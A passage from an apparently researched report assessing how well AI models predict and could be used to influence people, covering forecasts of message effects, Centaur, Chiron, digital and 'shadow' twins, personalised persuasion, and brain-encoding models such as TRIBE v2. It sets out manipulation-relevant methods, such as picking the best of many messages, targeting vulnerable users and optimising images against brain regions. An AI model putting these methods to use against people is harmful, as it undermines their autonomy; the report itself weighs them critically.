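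The successful tests answer some of these objections. GPT-4's results on unpublished studies and Vivalt's use of later papers make it unlikely that the models were mostly remembering results. In Vivalt's test, newer models also clearly beat a forecast of zero. Both tests compared predicted effects with real ones, so neither relied on realistic answers.

Exaggeration also looks fixable. Shao and colleagues shrank GPT-4's forecasts by a factor estimated from the other studies. The forecasts' squared error had been 10% lower than that from always predicting zero, and the adjustment made it 66% lower. In Vivalt's test, the line of best fit between forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86 to 0.90 for the three newest models, where 1 is ideal, so their bias was much smaller than GPT-4's doubling.

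Newer models can also underestimate a message's effect. Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments that told people how many others were concerned about climate change. They found no sign of overestimation, and the simulated people's beliefs about what others think moved by only 0.065 standard deviations, compared with 0.351 for real people.

The tests do much less to answer the objections about behaviour, subgroups and interactions. For instance, Vivalt's main results do not separate what people did from what they said.

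### Choosing the best of many messages

A manipulator could write many messages, forecast the effect of each, and send only the one with the best forecast. It would hardly matter if the forecasts exaggerated the effects, since the manipulator only needs to rank the messages. The value of the forecasts depends on the number of messages (*N*), how much their true effects differ (the standard deviation σ), and how closely the forecasts follow those effects (the correlation *r*).

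Suppose that forecasts and true effects both follow bell curves. A message whose forecast is one standard deviation above average will then have a true effect that is *r* × σ above average, on average. The best of 10 forecasts is typically 1.54 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. These figures are the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard normal distribution, so:

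expected gain = *r* × σ × (expected maximum of *N* standard normals)

With *r* = 0.5 and σ = 2 points, sending the message predicted to work best out of 10 gains about 1.5 points over sending one at random. Choosing from 100 messages gains about 2.5 points, only about 1.6 times as much for ten times as many messages. An LLM can draft a hundred messages almost for free, but the benefit of each additional draft shrinks quickly.

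The 2-point figure is invented. Finding a realistic σ requires many messages, all tested the same way, with the failures included. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) uses such a collection from Swayable, a company that tests political ads. It covers 617 video ads that 51 Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns tested in 146 experiments around the 2018 and 2020 American elections, with more than 500,000 respondents. Some respondents watched an ad, and others watched an unrelated public service video, such as one about texting while driving. In most experiments, respondents then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate, but in some they said only how favourably they viewed the candidate. The researchers received every experiment that met their criteria, so campaigns could not leave out the ads that failed.

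The average ad moved voting intentions by between 0.8 and 2.3 points, depending on the election. The differences between ads were smaller still. Hewitt and colleagues estimated σ after removing the random noise in each test, and the table applies their figures to the formula with *r* = 0.5. ("Downballot" races are those below the presidency.)

| Setting | Average effect (points) | σ (points) | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 100 |
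|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | – | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2018 elections | 2.27 | 1.42 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.43 |

The original article's text gives the 2018 σ as 1.5 points, but *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects this to 1.4. The 2020 downballot figure is the least certain, and the true value could be close to zero.

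In the 2020 elections, the gain is therefore about a quarter or less of what the invented example suggests. Better AI could not raise it much. Even a perfect forecast (*r* = 1) would only double the numbers in the last two columns, because there is little to gain from choosing the best ad when all the ads work about equally well.

### Is a correlation of 0.5 realistic?

It may well be too high for political ads. Hewitt and colleagues tested many popular theories about what makes an ad persuasive, such as using anger, citing facts or featuring ordinary people. Almost none of these features predicted success consistently, and what worked in one election often failed in the next. The one partial exception was pushiness, which in 2020 predicted how favourably viewers saw the candidate but not how they intended to vote. An LLM that has learned from past campaigns could have the same problem.

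The differences are also small compared with the errors in current forecasts. Even in 2018, the standard deviation of the ads' true effects was only about 0.03 on the scale of Cohen's *d*, while GPT-6 Astra's median error on economics experiments was 0.053. This comparison makes the model look slightly worse than it is, because some of its errors would affect every ad in a set equally and leave their order intact, and some of the apparent error is noise in the published results. Still, the gains in the table would halve if *r* were 0.25.

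If a model did reach 0.5, it would replace a surprisingly large experiment. A test with *n* people per ad is as informative as a forecast with correlation *r* when:

*n* = (*s*² / σ²) × *r*² / (1 − *r*²)

*s* is the spread of individual answers, which is 50 points if voters split evenly between two candidates. For the 2020 downballot races, that gives about 3,800 people per ad, or $9,400 at the $2.50 per person that Hewitt and colleagues assume. Adjusting for people's earlier political views would reduce the number of people, perhaps a lot. The real tests in that group used about 350 people per ad, so a campaign might learn more from a forecast of this quality than from many of the tests it now pays for.

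### From survey points to votes

An ad has a much smaller effect in a real campaign than in a survey taken right after people see it, partly because the effect fades. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that survey effects are about 100 times larger, and the errata don't change that estimate. At that ratio, the 0.36-point gain from picking the best of 10 downballot ads would be about 36 votes per million viewings. The average ad would win about 118 votes per million.

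The gain is larger in relative terms. Across the three sets of elections, σ is about half the average effect, so an ad picked as the best of 10 with *r* = 0.5 is about 39% more effective than average. If an untested ad wins votes at $200 each, the figure Hewitt and colleagues use, the selected ad would win them at about $144 each. This assumes that, outside the survey, the differences between ads shrink in the same proportion as their average effect. Hewitt and colleagues make the same assumption and say that, to their knowledge, nobody has tested it.

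Well-funded campaigns can already do better by testing ads on people. In Hewitt and colleagues' simulations, a campaign with $5 million for ads and testing gains about 15,200 extra votes from testing, which lowers its overall cost to about $124 per vote. A campaign with $1 million gains about 1,600 extra votes and pays about $152 per vote overall. These costs include making and testing the ads, whereas the $144 figure excludes the cost of making ten ads. Forecasts would therefore help most when messages are cheap to produce and the sender can't afford proper tests, as with a fringe group that writes its own social media posts.

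Political ads may be a poor guide to other kinds of influence, because voters usually know which party they prefer and many ads compete for their attention. False health claims or fraudulent offers could vary far more in how well they work than political ads do, which would make a good forecast more useful. If someone optimises messages against an LLM, the resulting text may exploit the model's quirks rather than people's, so a correlation measured on ordinary messages could overstate how well the forecasts would work.

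## Models that predict individual people

A forecast for a group gives the average effect of a message. The platform in Diego's case needs to predict how Diego himself would react, which requires a model that can use information about him.

### From many people to one

Developers usually build such a model in two stages. First they train it on many people's choices, so that it learns which answers tend to go together. For example, people who say they plan tomorrow's tasks the night before probably also say they pay their bills on time. Then they condition the model on one person by putting that person's earlier answers, essays or posts in the prompt, and have it predict the person's next answer.

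In training, the model gives a probability to each possible answer, and its loss on a question is:

loss = −log *P*(the answer the person gave | the person's records, the question)

Conditioning doesn't change the model itself. Once a company has a trained model, predicting someone new takes only their records and a prompt.

### Centaur

The best-known example is Centaur, described in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). Binz, Akata and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight LLM from Meta. They trained it on Psych-101, a set of written transcripts of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. In a typical task, a participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines without knowing which pays better.

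Centaur predicts each choice from the instructions and the choices the person has made so far. Its average loss on people outside the training data was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised cognitive models and 0.58 for the original Llama. A loss of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% (e^−0.44) to the choice the person made, while the specialised models gave about 57%. Centaur also beat Llama on tasks it had not trained on, including a set of logic questions.

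These improvements are real, but they come from laboratory tasks. Predicting someone's next slot machine pull from their previous twenty is very different from predicting which appeal would make them donate.

### The dispute over Centaur

The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), described the model as the first to meet most of the criteria that the cognitive scientist Allen Newell had set for a unified model of the mind. The published version was more cautious, but many cognitive scientists still objected. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. They argue that a real theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. Centaur proposes no mechanisms, so it could learn to fit impossible data as easily as real data.

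The psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times differ considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that other LLMs, given only information about the structure of one of Centaur's main tasks, sometimes fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model works the way people do.

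Most of this matters little to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Two other tests matter more, because they check whether the predictions hold up in new conditions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with an instruction to always choose option J. A model that followed it would have stopped resembling the human participants, but Centaur still predicted their choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding suspect that Centaur relies on patterns in the sequence of answers, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. It predicted better with the real instructions, so it doesn't ignore them completely.

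In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish predicting a person's next choice from generating a whole series of choices. Suppose one of two slot machines pays better for 50 turns, and then the other does. The rule "same as last time" correctly predicts most of a person's choices, but a simulated player that follows it never switches machines. When Centaur generated each choice in this task from its own earlier ones, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs it never switched. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur scored about as well as people playing a similar game by itself. Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on that game and found that it did not reproduce people's typical tendency to explore more when more turns are left.

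This weakness would matter more to someone rehearsing a long campaign on a simulated person than to a platform that sees what its users actually do after every step and only has to predict the next one.

### Chiron

Chiron, which a team at Peking University released in November 2026, can work from more varied records, including questionnaires, essays and social media posts. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, started from the open-weight LLM Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and trained it on three objectives at once:

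1. Measure traits. Chiron reads a person's records and scores them on traits such as extraversion, depression and self-esteem, 109 in all. It doesn't write the scores as text, which tends to make LLMs give flattering, middling ratings. A separate component reads them from the model's internal state, and training reduces the squared difference from a reference score, such as the person's result on a questionnaire.
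2. Predict answers. The team hides some of a person's answers, and Chiron learns to predict them from the rest.
3. Simulate populations. Published experiments rarely include each participant's answers, so the team created artificial participants whose answers match the published averages, spreads and effects. Chiron learns to produce the same range of answers.

The total loss is the sum of the prediction loss, the population loss, and eight times the measurement loss. Training and testing used 288,307 records, containing about 1.4 million answers and 99,953 trait scores. About half of the records used to train the measurement part are synthetic, as are all the participants in the simulated experiments.

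Ye and colleagues compared Chiron with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

| Test | Chiron | The three other LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's own reports of their traits | 0.390 | 0.320–0.353 |
| Individual answers predicted correctly, 29 domains | 50.4% | 39.3–41.8% |
| The same, for 4 questionnaires left out of prediction training | 39.1% | 31.2–37.0% |
| Average error in an experiment's effect (Cohen's *d*) | 0.224 | 1.254–3.895 |
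| Direction of the effect correct | 90.5% | 78.6–83.3% |

The other models may be able to do better on individual answers, because they ran that test with their reasoning turned off.

The largest difference is in the simulated experiments. The other LLMs' simulated participants gave answers that were too similar, which inflates Cohen's *d* and can make a slight effect look very large. Chiron largely avoids this problem. It was also much better at identifying experiments that had found no effect, although it missed more of the real effects. But the error figures rest on only 25 effects from eight studies, and the average error of 0.224 is larger than a conventionally small effect, so Chiron is probably too imprecise for choosing between similar messages. Chiron also learned from published effects, which may have led it to exaggerate effects as they do.

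### How often Chiron is wrong

On average, Chiron predicts about half of a person's answers incorrectly, but this counts near misses as errors, such as predicting 4 on a five-point scale when the person answered 5. Accuracy varies widely, from 28.5% on a questionnaire about humour to 88.7% on questions about bloggers' habits. Another LLM wrote both the questions about bloggers and the correct answers, using the bloggers' posts rather than answers from the bloggers themselves.

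Much of Chiron's lead comes from familiarity with the questionnaires. It beat the best other LLM by about 10 percentage points in the 25 domains it had trained on, but by only 2 points on the four questionnaires left out of prediction training. Three of those four had still contributed data to the measurement training. On the fourth, a personality questionnaire called SAPA, Chiron scored 34.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0%. Someone whose question about a person is unfamiliar to Chiron might therefore do about as well with an ordinary LLM.

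The trait scores are also rough. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for 15% of the variation between people. If scores and traits both follow bell curves, the chance that someone is on the side of the average that the model puts them on is:

1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π

This gives 63% for Chiron and 61% for the best of the other LLMs, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

If someone used scores this accurate to find the most anxious 10% of a population, about 26% of the people they picked would belong to that group. A therapist could not responsibly treat patients on that basis, but an advertiser might be happy with it, because it is 2.6 times better than picking at random and a wasted advert costs very little.

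Some of the predictions are sensitive. When Chiron had to pick the mental-health condition linked to the person who wrote a set of tweets, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 17 to 23% for the other LLMs. Ye and colleagues warn that models like theirs could enable targeted persuasion or manipulation. They say Chiron is for scientific research only, but they have published the model.

### Digital twins

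A fuller record of someone might allow better predictions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then used the transcripts to build a digital twin of each person. The twins reproduced people's answers to a large social survey with 85% accuracy.

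*Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that the 85% score for interview-based twins is relative to how well people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a twin that matches 68% of that person's answers scores 85%. Twins built only from demographic facts scored about 70% on the same scale, so the interview added roughly 15 points.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test with less encouraging results. The researchers used twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from luxury goods to misinformation, and compared 1,784 of them with their twins on 164 outcomes. Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers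 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83.

| What the LLM had about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with the real answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no LLM) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers, which took people nearly two and a half hours to give, made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. The answers did somewhat improve predictions of who would score higher or lower than others on a question, which advertisers need to know when choosing an audience. The twins answered more like an LLM with no personal information than like the people they were supposed to represent. The twins were also less accurate for people with lower incomes or less education.

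The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Park and colleagues calculated correlations across many questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across many people for each question. A twin can do well on the first measure by reflecting views that almost everyone holds, such as that honesty is good and theft is bad, but those views don't distinguish one person from another.

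Peng and colleagues got most of their results from GPT-4.1, and switching to the newer GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did not help. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality questionnaires. The models' predictions mostly stayed close to the population average, which kept the average error low but captured little about the individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a possible cause. On the Psych-201 benchmark, the training that turns an LLM into a chatbot made it behave less like people, and asking the chatbot to play a particular person did not improve its predictions about that person.

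### Shadow twins and commercial products

The people in these studies agreed to take part. Bonagiri and colleagues use the term "shadow twin" for a model of someone built without their knowledge or meaningful consent, for example from platform logs, purchased data or workplace monitoring. They argue that a main reason to build one would be to influence the person more effectively. Much of the necessary data already exists, which makes shadow twins plausible but doesn't show that anyone is using them. A shadow twin would be built without a two-hour interview, so it might be less accurate than the twins described above, but platform logs record what people do as well as what they say about themselves.

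Several companies sell related products. Peng and colleagues mention Simile, a startup that grew out of Park's work and raised $100 million, and Aaru, which sells synthetic market research. In November 2026 the New York startup millionways launched Thorsten-4, which builds profiles from material such as interviews, emails and calls and simulates how a person might respond. The company reports 90% predictive accuracy. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026) argues that to prove this, the company would have to define the behaviour in advance, test the model on new people and show where it fails. The definition matters because even random answers scored 63% on Peng and colleagues' measure.

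None of this shows that these companies build shadow twins, but in practice their work could come close to it. As MoveTheNeedle.news points out, a customer who agrees to have a call recorded for quality assurance has little reason to expect the company to infer their motives from it.

### Does personalising a message make it more persuasive?

Experiments with LLM-written messages have had mixed results. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a set of experiments in which GPT-3 wrote adverts for people with particular personalities. People who fitted the profile rated the adverts as more persuasive and were willing to pay $117 more for a trip to Rome. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that matching messages to personality worked even when people knew that an AI had written them, though the effect was stronger for openness and extraversion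 than for other traits.

The same survey covers a political experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which GPT-4 tailored messages to as many as nine facts about each person. On average, these messages worked no better than a well-written generic one. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites other large studies that found little benefit from targeting over a strong generic prompt.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two donation experiments. Personalised messages raised more money than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. Messages personalised for a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than generic ones in both.

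The positive results are weaker than they appear. Some are based on ratings of how persuasive a message seems, which may not match its actual effect. *Sensed but Not Told* describes conversations about charity in which an AI's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on their donations. In another often-cited result, GPT-4 was given basic demographic information about its opponent and was more persuasive than human debaters in about 64% of the debates where one side did better. Some of that advantage may come from GPT-4 being a better debater than people, rather than from the personal information.

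Comparisons with mismatched messages also make personalisation look better than it is. If a mismatch puts people off, a matched message can beat it without beating a generic one. The cost of a mismatch matters outside experiments too, because real profiles are often wrong. If a profile is right with probability *p*, a matched message gains *g* over a generic one and a mismatched message loses *c*, then:

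expected gain = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose a platform divides people into two types using a trait score as accurate as Chiron's, so that the probability *p* of a correct match is 0.63. If the gain from a match, *g*, equals the loss from a mismatch, *c*, the platform gets only 26% of the gain that perfect profiles would give. If the loss is twice the gain, the platform would do better to send everyone the generic message.

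*Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that asking whether personalisation can help is not very useful, because a personalised message can do everything a generic one can and more. That is true of the best possible personalised message, but a sender who doesn't know which version is best may choose one that works less well than the generic message.

### Why prediction may not give leverage

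Predicting what someone will do is different from being able to change it. A lifelong supporter of one party is easy to predict but very hard to persuade to switch. To influence someone, a sender needs to know how a message would change that person's behaviour. Nobody can observe this directly, because at any given moment the person either sees the message or doesn't. A model trained on people's answers therefore gets much more information about what they are like than about what would change them.

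Knowing the person also helps only if people respond differently to the same messages. The formula for choosing the best of many messages applies here, but σ is now the typical difference between one person's response to a message and the average response to it. Suppose there are ten messages that are equally good on average, σ is 1 point, and the model's predictions of these differences correlate at 0.2 with the truth, about the same as the twins' correlation with people's answers. Choosing a message for each person would then gain about 0.3 points over sending everyone the same one. The gain may be smaller, because predicting a response to a message is probably harder than predicting an answer.

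Peng and colleagues' twins were poor guides to the weaknesses that a manipulator would want to exploit. People tend to accept whichever option is already selected, which is called the default effect. The twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known experiment, probably because the experiment was in the LLM's training data, but not in a new one. They also failed to reproduce two other known quirks of human choice, and their answers tended to be better informed and more rational than those of the people they represented.

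The experiments on personalised messages mostly test what to say. A model of someone might be more useful for deciding whom to contact or when, as Bonagiri and colleagues suggest with their example of a platform that simulates when a user is most emotionally vulnerable. Choosing whom to contact by even the rough scores above would work better than choosing at random. The platform in Diego's case may not need a twin to decide when to contact him, since its records already show that he spends more when he feels ashamed.

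## Models that predict brain activity

Encoding models predict brain activity from what a person sees, hears or reads, whereas the simulated respondents and digital twins described so far predict what people say or do. Marketers are interested in brain activity because it might reveal reactions that people can't put into words or would rather not admit. If it does, a model that predicts those reactions without a scanner could help manipulators as well as neuroscientists.

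### What a brain scan measures

Most encoding models are trained on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects this change in small blocks of tissue, each containing a huge number of neurons. The change peaks about five seconds after someone sees or hears something, whereas neurons fire within milliseconds, so fMRI shows where activity changes much better than it shows when.

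Decoding models work in the opposite direction, using a person's brain activity to reconstruct what they saw or heard. They need a person in a scanner every time, whereas an encoding model needs scans only for training. After that, anyone who has the model can run it on any film or advert.

### How TRIBE v2 works

Meta released the encoding model TRIBE v2 in March 2026. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it turns a film clip into predicted brain activity:

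1. Three existing AI networks process the clip. One handles the video, one the sound and one the transcript. Their parameters stay fixed throughout.
2. TRIBE v2 takes the networks' internal representations of the clip, known as features, and compresses them into 1,152 numbers for each half-second.
3. A transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, combines these numbers over 100 seconds, so a prediction can depend on what happened earlier in the clip.
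4. A final layer converts the result into predicted activity, once per second, at 20,484 points on the cortex (the brain's outer layer). The model can also predict activity in eight deeper, "subcortical" regions.

Training reduces the squared difference between predicted and recorded activity. The final layer has separate parameters for each person in the training data. About a tenth of the time during training, the model uses a shared set of parameters instead, which lets it predict the response of someone it has never seen. With the shared parameters, it predicts an average response rather than any particular person's, although Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) calls the model a "digital twin of human neural activity".

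The project used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. It trained the model on scans from 25 of them and tested it on scans from the other 695. Four of the 25, who watched films and the sitcom *Friends* in the scanner, supplied about 60% of the training hours.

### How accurate it is

The main test compares the model's predictions with the average response of a group of new people watching or listening to the same thing. On the best dataset, recorded with the strongest scanner and the most repeated clips, the correlation was near 0.4, which accounts for about 16% of the variation in the group's response. Single scans are noisy, and the typical participant's own scan correlated with the group's response only about half as well as the model's predictions did.

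This comparison allows a rough estimate of how many real scans the model can replace. Suppose each person's scan is the shared response plus independent noise. If one scan has a correlation of *r*₁ with the shared response, the average of *n* people's scans has a correlation of:

*r*ₙ = 1 / √(1 + (1/*r*₁² − 1)/*n*)

With *r*₁ = 0.2, averaging five people's scans gives about 0.4, so TRIBE v2 does roughly as well as scanning five people. Averaging 44 people's scans would give about 0.8.

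Predicting one person's activity is harder. An earlier version of TRIBE won a 2025 competition against 262 other teams with an average correlation of 0.21 between predicted and measured activity across four people. Predictions improve if the model trains further on up to an hour of someone's own scans, but these would be difficult to get without that person's knowledge, unlike the logs a platform can use to build a shadow twin.

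Accuracy rose as d'Ascoli and colleagues added training data, with no sign of levelling off. Each doubling of the scanning hours improved accuracy by about the same amount. Further gains are therefore likely, but each will need more scanning than the last.

### Classic experiments in simulation

d'Ascoli and colleagues also repeated classic experiments without participants. They gave TRIBE v2 pictures of faces, places, bodies and written characters, each lasting one second, and compared its predictions with scans from a real version of the experiment. The model picked out the right region for each category, including the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects. It also predicted that whole sentences would engage the left side of the brain more than lists of words do, and identified two regions that respond differently to sentences about emotional and physical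 pain.

These results were already well known, so the researchers could tell when the model was right. Judging this is much harder with a new question, and later tests have found some large gaps. In a real brain, each half of the visual field activates the opposite side of the visual cortex. Strawa (2026), in *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, found no such pattern in TRIBE v2, because the model averages its video features over the whole picture, which discards most information about where things are. d'Ascoli and colleagues had expected this averaging to reduce accuracy in early visual areas. A web designer therefore probably couldn't use the model to decide where on a page to put a button or a warning.

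TRIBE v2 also doesn't account for a viewer's goals. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) tested it on charts from an earlier experiment in which people had to answer questions about what they saw. There was no simple way to give the model the questions, so its predictions were based only on the charts. It would likewise predict the same brain activity for a shopper comparing prices and one browsing idly if both were looking at the same page.

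### Searching for an image that drives a brain region

For misuse, the most important step is to run an encoding model in reverse, by choosing a brain response and searching for something that produces it. If the model predicts a response *f*(*x*) to an image *x*, a computer can work out how a small change to each pixel would alter the prediction, then change the image in the direction that raises it:

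new *x* = *x* + *η* × ∇*f*(*x*)

Here ∇*f*(*x*) is the direction of steepest increase and *η* is the step size. The search usually starts from random noise and takes thousands of steps.

Bashivan et al. (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, showed that a model could be used to control neurons in living brains. They recorded from neurons in V4, a visual area, in three macaque monkeys and modelled how the neurons responded to pictures. They then used the model to create images that would drive chosen neurons, and could control whole groups of neurons largely independently, although they called the method "not yet perfect". According to Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan suggested that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion could help relieve disorders such as depression. The same model could presumably also help someone make people feel worse.

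Later studies tested the idea in people. In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) created images meant to activate each of five visual regions and showed them to two people in a scanner. Four of the five regions responded more strongly to the images made for them than to the others, though several of these differences were not statistically significant. Images made from four people's data also worked on four new people, with significant results in three regions.

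The amygdala, a small subcortical region involved in emotion, might be more useful to a manipulator than visual regions. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used models fitted to eight people to create images designed to raise or lower amygdala activity, then scanned six new people as they viewed the images. They compared five sets of 65 images: the synthetic "high" and "low" images, and the photographs that the models had ranked highest, lowest and closest to neutral out of 72,000.

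The synthetic high images raised amygdala activity compared with the neutral photographs. The low images reduced it slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. The synthetic images also did no better than the best photographs. Most of the high images showed faces with strong expressions, including smiles, and most of the low ones showed buildings and vehicles. An advertiser could easily learn that expressive faces get an emotional response without using a brain model.

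The search looks more powerful in a study that did not test its images on people. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) used TRIBE v2 and a single consumer graphics card to create images for seven visual regions. The best image for the fusiform face area had recognisable facial features and a predicted response of 0.34, compared with 0.08 for a photograph of a face and −0.02 for random noise. The comparison used only one photograph, and Bladon and Bent warn that the search may exploit quirks of the model. When they allowed colour, the search added fine textures that raised the predicted response without making the image look more like a face.

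Chen and colleagues used a different model and targeted a different region, but their result suggests that real brains may not respond so strongly. As with messages optimised against an LLM, the search tends to find images whose effect the model overestimates.

### Working backwards from a predicted scan

Images are a convenient test because a computer can adjust them pixel by pixel. Text is harder to adjust this way, but in *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, Bracher, Intes and Radev (2026) used another method to try to recover the properties of news headlines from TRIBE v2's predictions. They described each set of five headlines by six settings (θ), each between 0 and 1, for how positive, energetic, forceful, subjective, certain and formal the wording should be.

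The method first simulates many examples. For each one, the computer picks settings at random, an LLM writes headlines to match, a speech program reads them aloud, and TRIBE v2 predicts the brain activity *X*. A second network then learns *q*(θ | *X*), which gives the probability of settings for a given pattern of activity. In principle, someone could start with the activity they want, find the settings that would produce it, and have an LLM write text to match.

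Training the second network on 10,000 sets of headlines from each of two small LLMs took about an hour on one graphics card. Its estimates for new headlines were clearly related to the true settings, but they were less accurate when it had trained on one LLM's headlines and was tested on the other's. It also estimated the settings better than an LLM that read the headlines and guessed, though the LLM had only instructions, while the network had learned from thousands of examples.

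The study used no human scans, so its results show only that TRIBE v2 preserves information about wording. This is not very surprising, since the model receives the words as input and the prompts tied the settings to obvious cues, such as "might" and "could" for low certainty. *X* is calculated entirely from the headlines and their audio, so it can't contain any information about the settings that isn't already in them.

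Bracher and colleagues suggest that neuromarketers, who apply brain research to advertising, could use similar tools to optimise a message against predicted brain and behavioural responses before paying for real tests. The marketers would also need to know which pattern of brain activity leads people to buy, which the study does not address.

### Changes too small to notice

Researchers can also shift people's judgements without using a model of the brain. Pixel changes that look like faint noise can make an image classifier, a network that labels pictures, mistake an elephant for a clock. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) tested whether such changes affect people too. In one experiment, participants saw two copies of the same picture, for example an omelette. One copy was altered to push classifiers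 towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, with no time limit.

With the smallest changes, at most 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, people picked the targeted copy 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A classifier that wasn't used to make the images picked it 85.3% of the time. Across three experiments with about 390 people each, the smallest changes had a Cohen's *d* of 0.18 to 0.20, which compares the average bias with the spread between participants. Larger changes had larger effects, and the average shift across all four sizes of change was about 4 percentage points in one experiment and 6 in the other two.

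Earlier evidence suggested otherwise. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reported that people and networks agreed on such images at near-chance levels once the researchers controlled for superficial clues and the answer options offered. But Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler changes to natural images and included controls, such as flipping the pattern of changes, so the effect they found is probably real.

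This effect is unlikely to matter much outside the laboratory, at least in this form. A picture of an omelette gives people almost no reason to choose either answer, so a tiny change to the image can decide their choice. When people had to say what was in a picture, even the larger changes caused few errors. Someone choosing a candidate or a bank usually has other information to rely on. Veerabadran and colleagues are still concerned, because software could make the changes automatically on a very large scale. They point out that nobody knows whether the method could alter an impression such as how trustworthy a politician looks.

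### Do brain scans predict what people buy?

A tool that targets brain activity is useful to a marketer only if that activity is related to behaviour. Neuroforecasting researchers scan a small group of people and use their average response to predict what a much larger market will do.

Paulo Albuquerque of the business school INSEAD and his colleagues tried this with groceries in *Does fMRI Data Improve Predictions of Product Adoption by Store Managers*. They scanned 44 people as they looked at 56 food and drink products and their prices, and gave them money to buy some. They also surveyed 1,451 customers of a large German retail chain. Dolan (2026) explains in *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?* that the team then tried to forecast how many of the chain's nearly 7,000 shops would stock each product and how well it would sell there.

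The survey was better at predicting what shops would stock. Adding it to data on prices and promotions cut forecasting errors by 11.3%, while the scans added little. The scans were best at predicting sales, improving accuracy by about 18% over the price and promotion data. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don’t)*, written by the researchers, says this advantage was largest, and statistically significant, for products that consumers considered innovative. For familiar products, people could report their own preferences fairly well.

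The researchers estimate that a scanning study of 50 products costs about €30,000, twice as much as a survey, and could save the chain about €56,000 a year in unsold stock and missed sales. Using both scans and surveys could save about €225,000, so the two methods seem to complement each other, partly because they predict different decisions. But 56 products is a small sample for comparing several forecasting methods, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

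Earlier studies had similar results. *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, describes a comparison of several ways to measure people's reactions to adverts. Questionnaires asking people how much they liked an advert best explained its effect on sales. Of the brain and body measures, fMRI explained the most beyond what the questionnaires did. Activity in the ventral striatum, a subcortical region involved in reward, was higher for more successful adverts.

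The Psychologist describes a study of six chocolate adverts in a supermarket, in which brain scans predicted sales well and people's stated preferences predicted them poorly. The two adverts that sold the most chocolate were the two the scans had ranked highest. But a random guess would pick the right pair one time in 15, and only 317 of more than 63,000 shoppers bought the chocolate. That is an average of about 53 buyers per advert, few enough for luck to affect the order.

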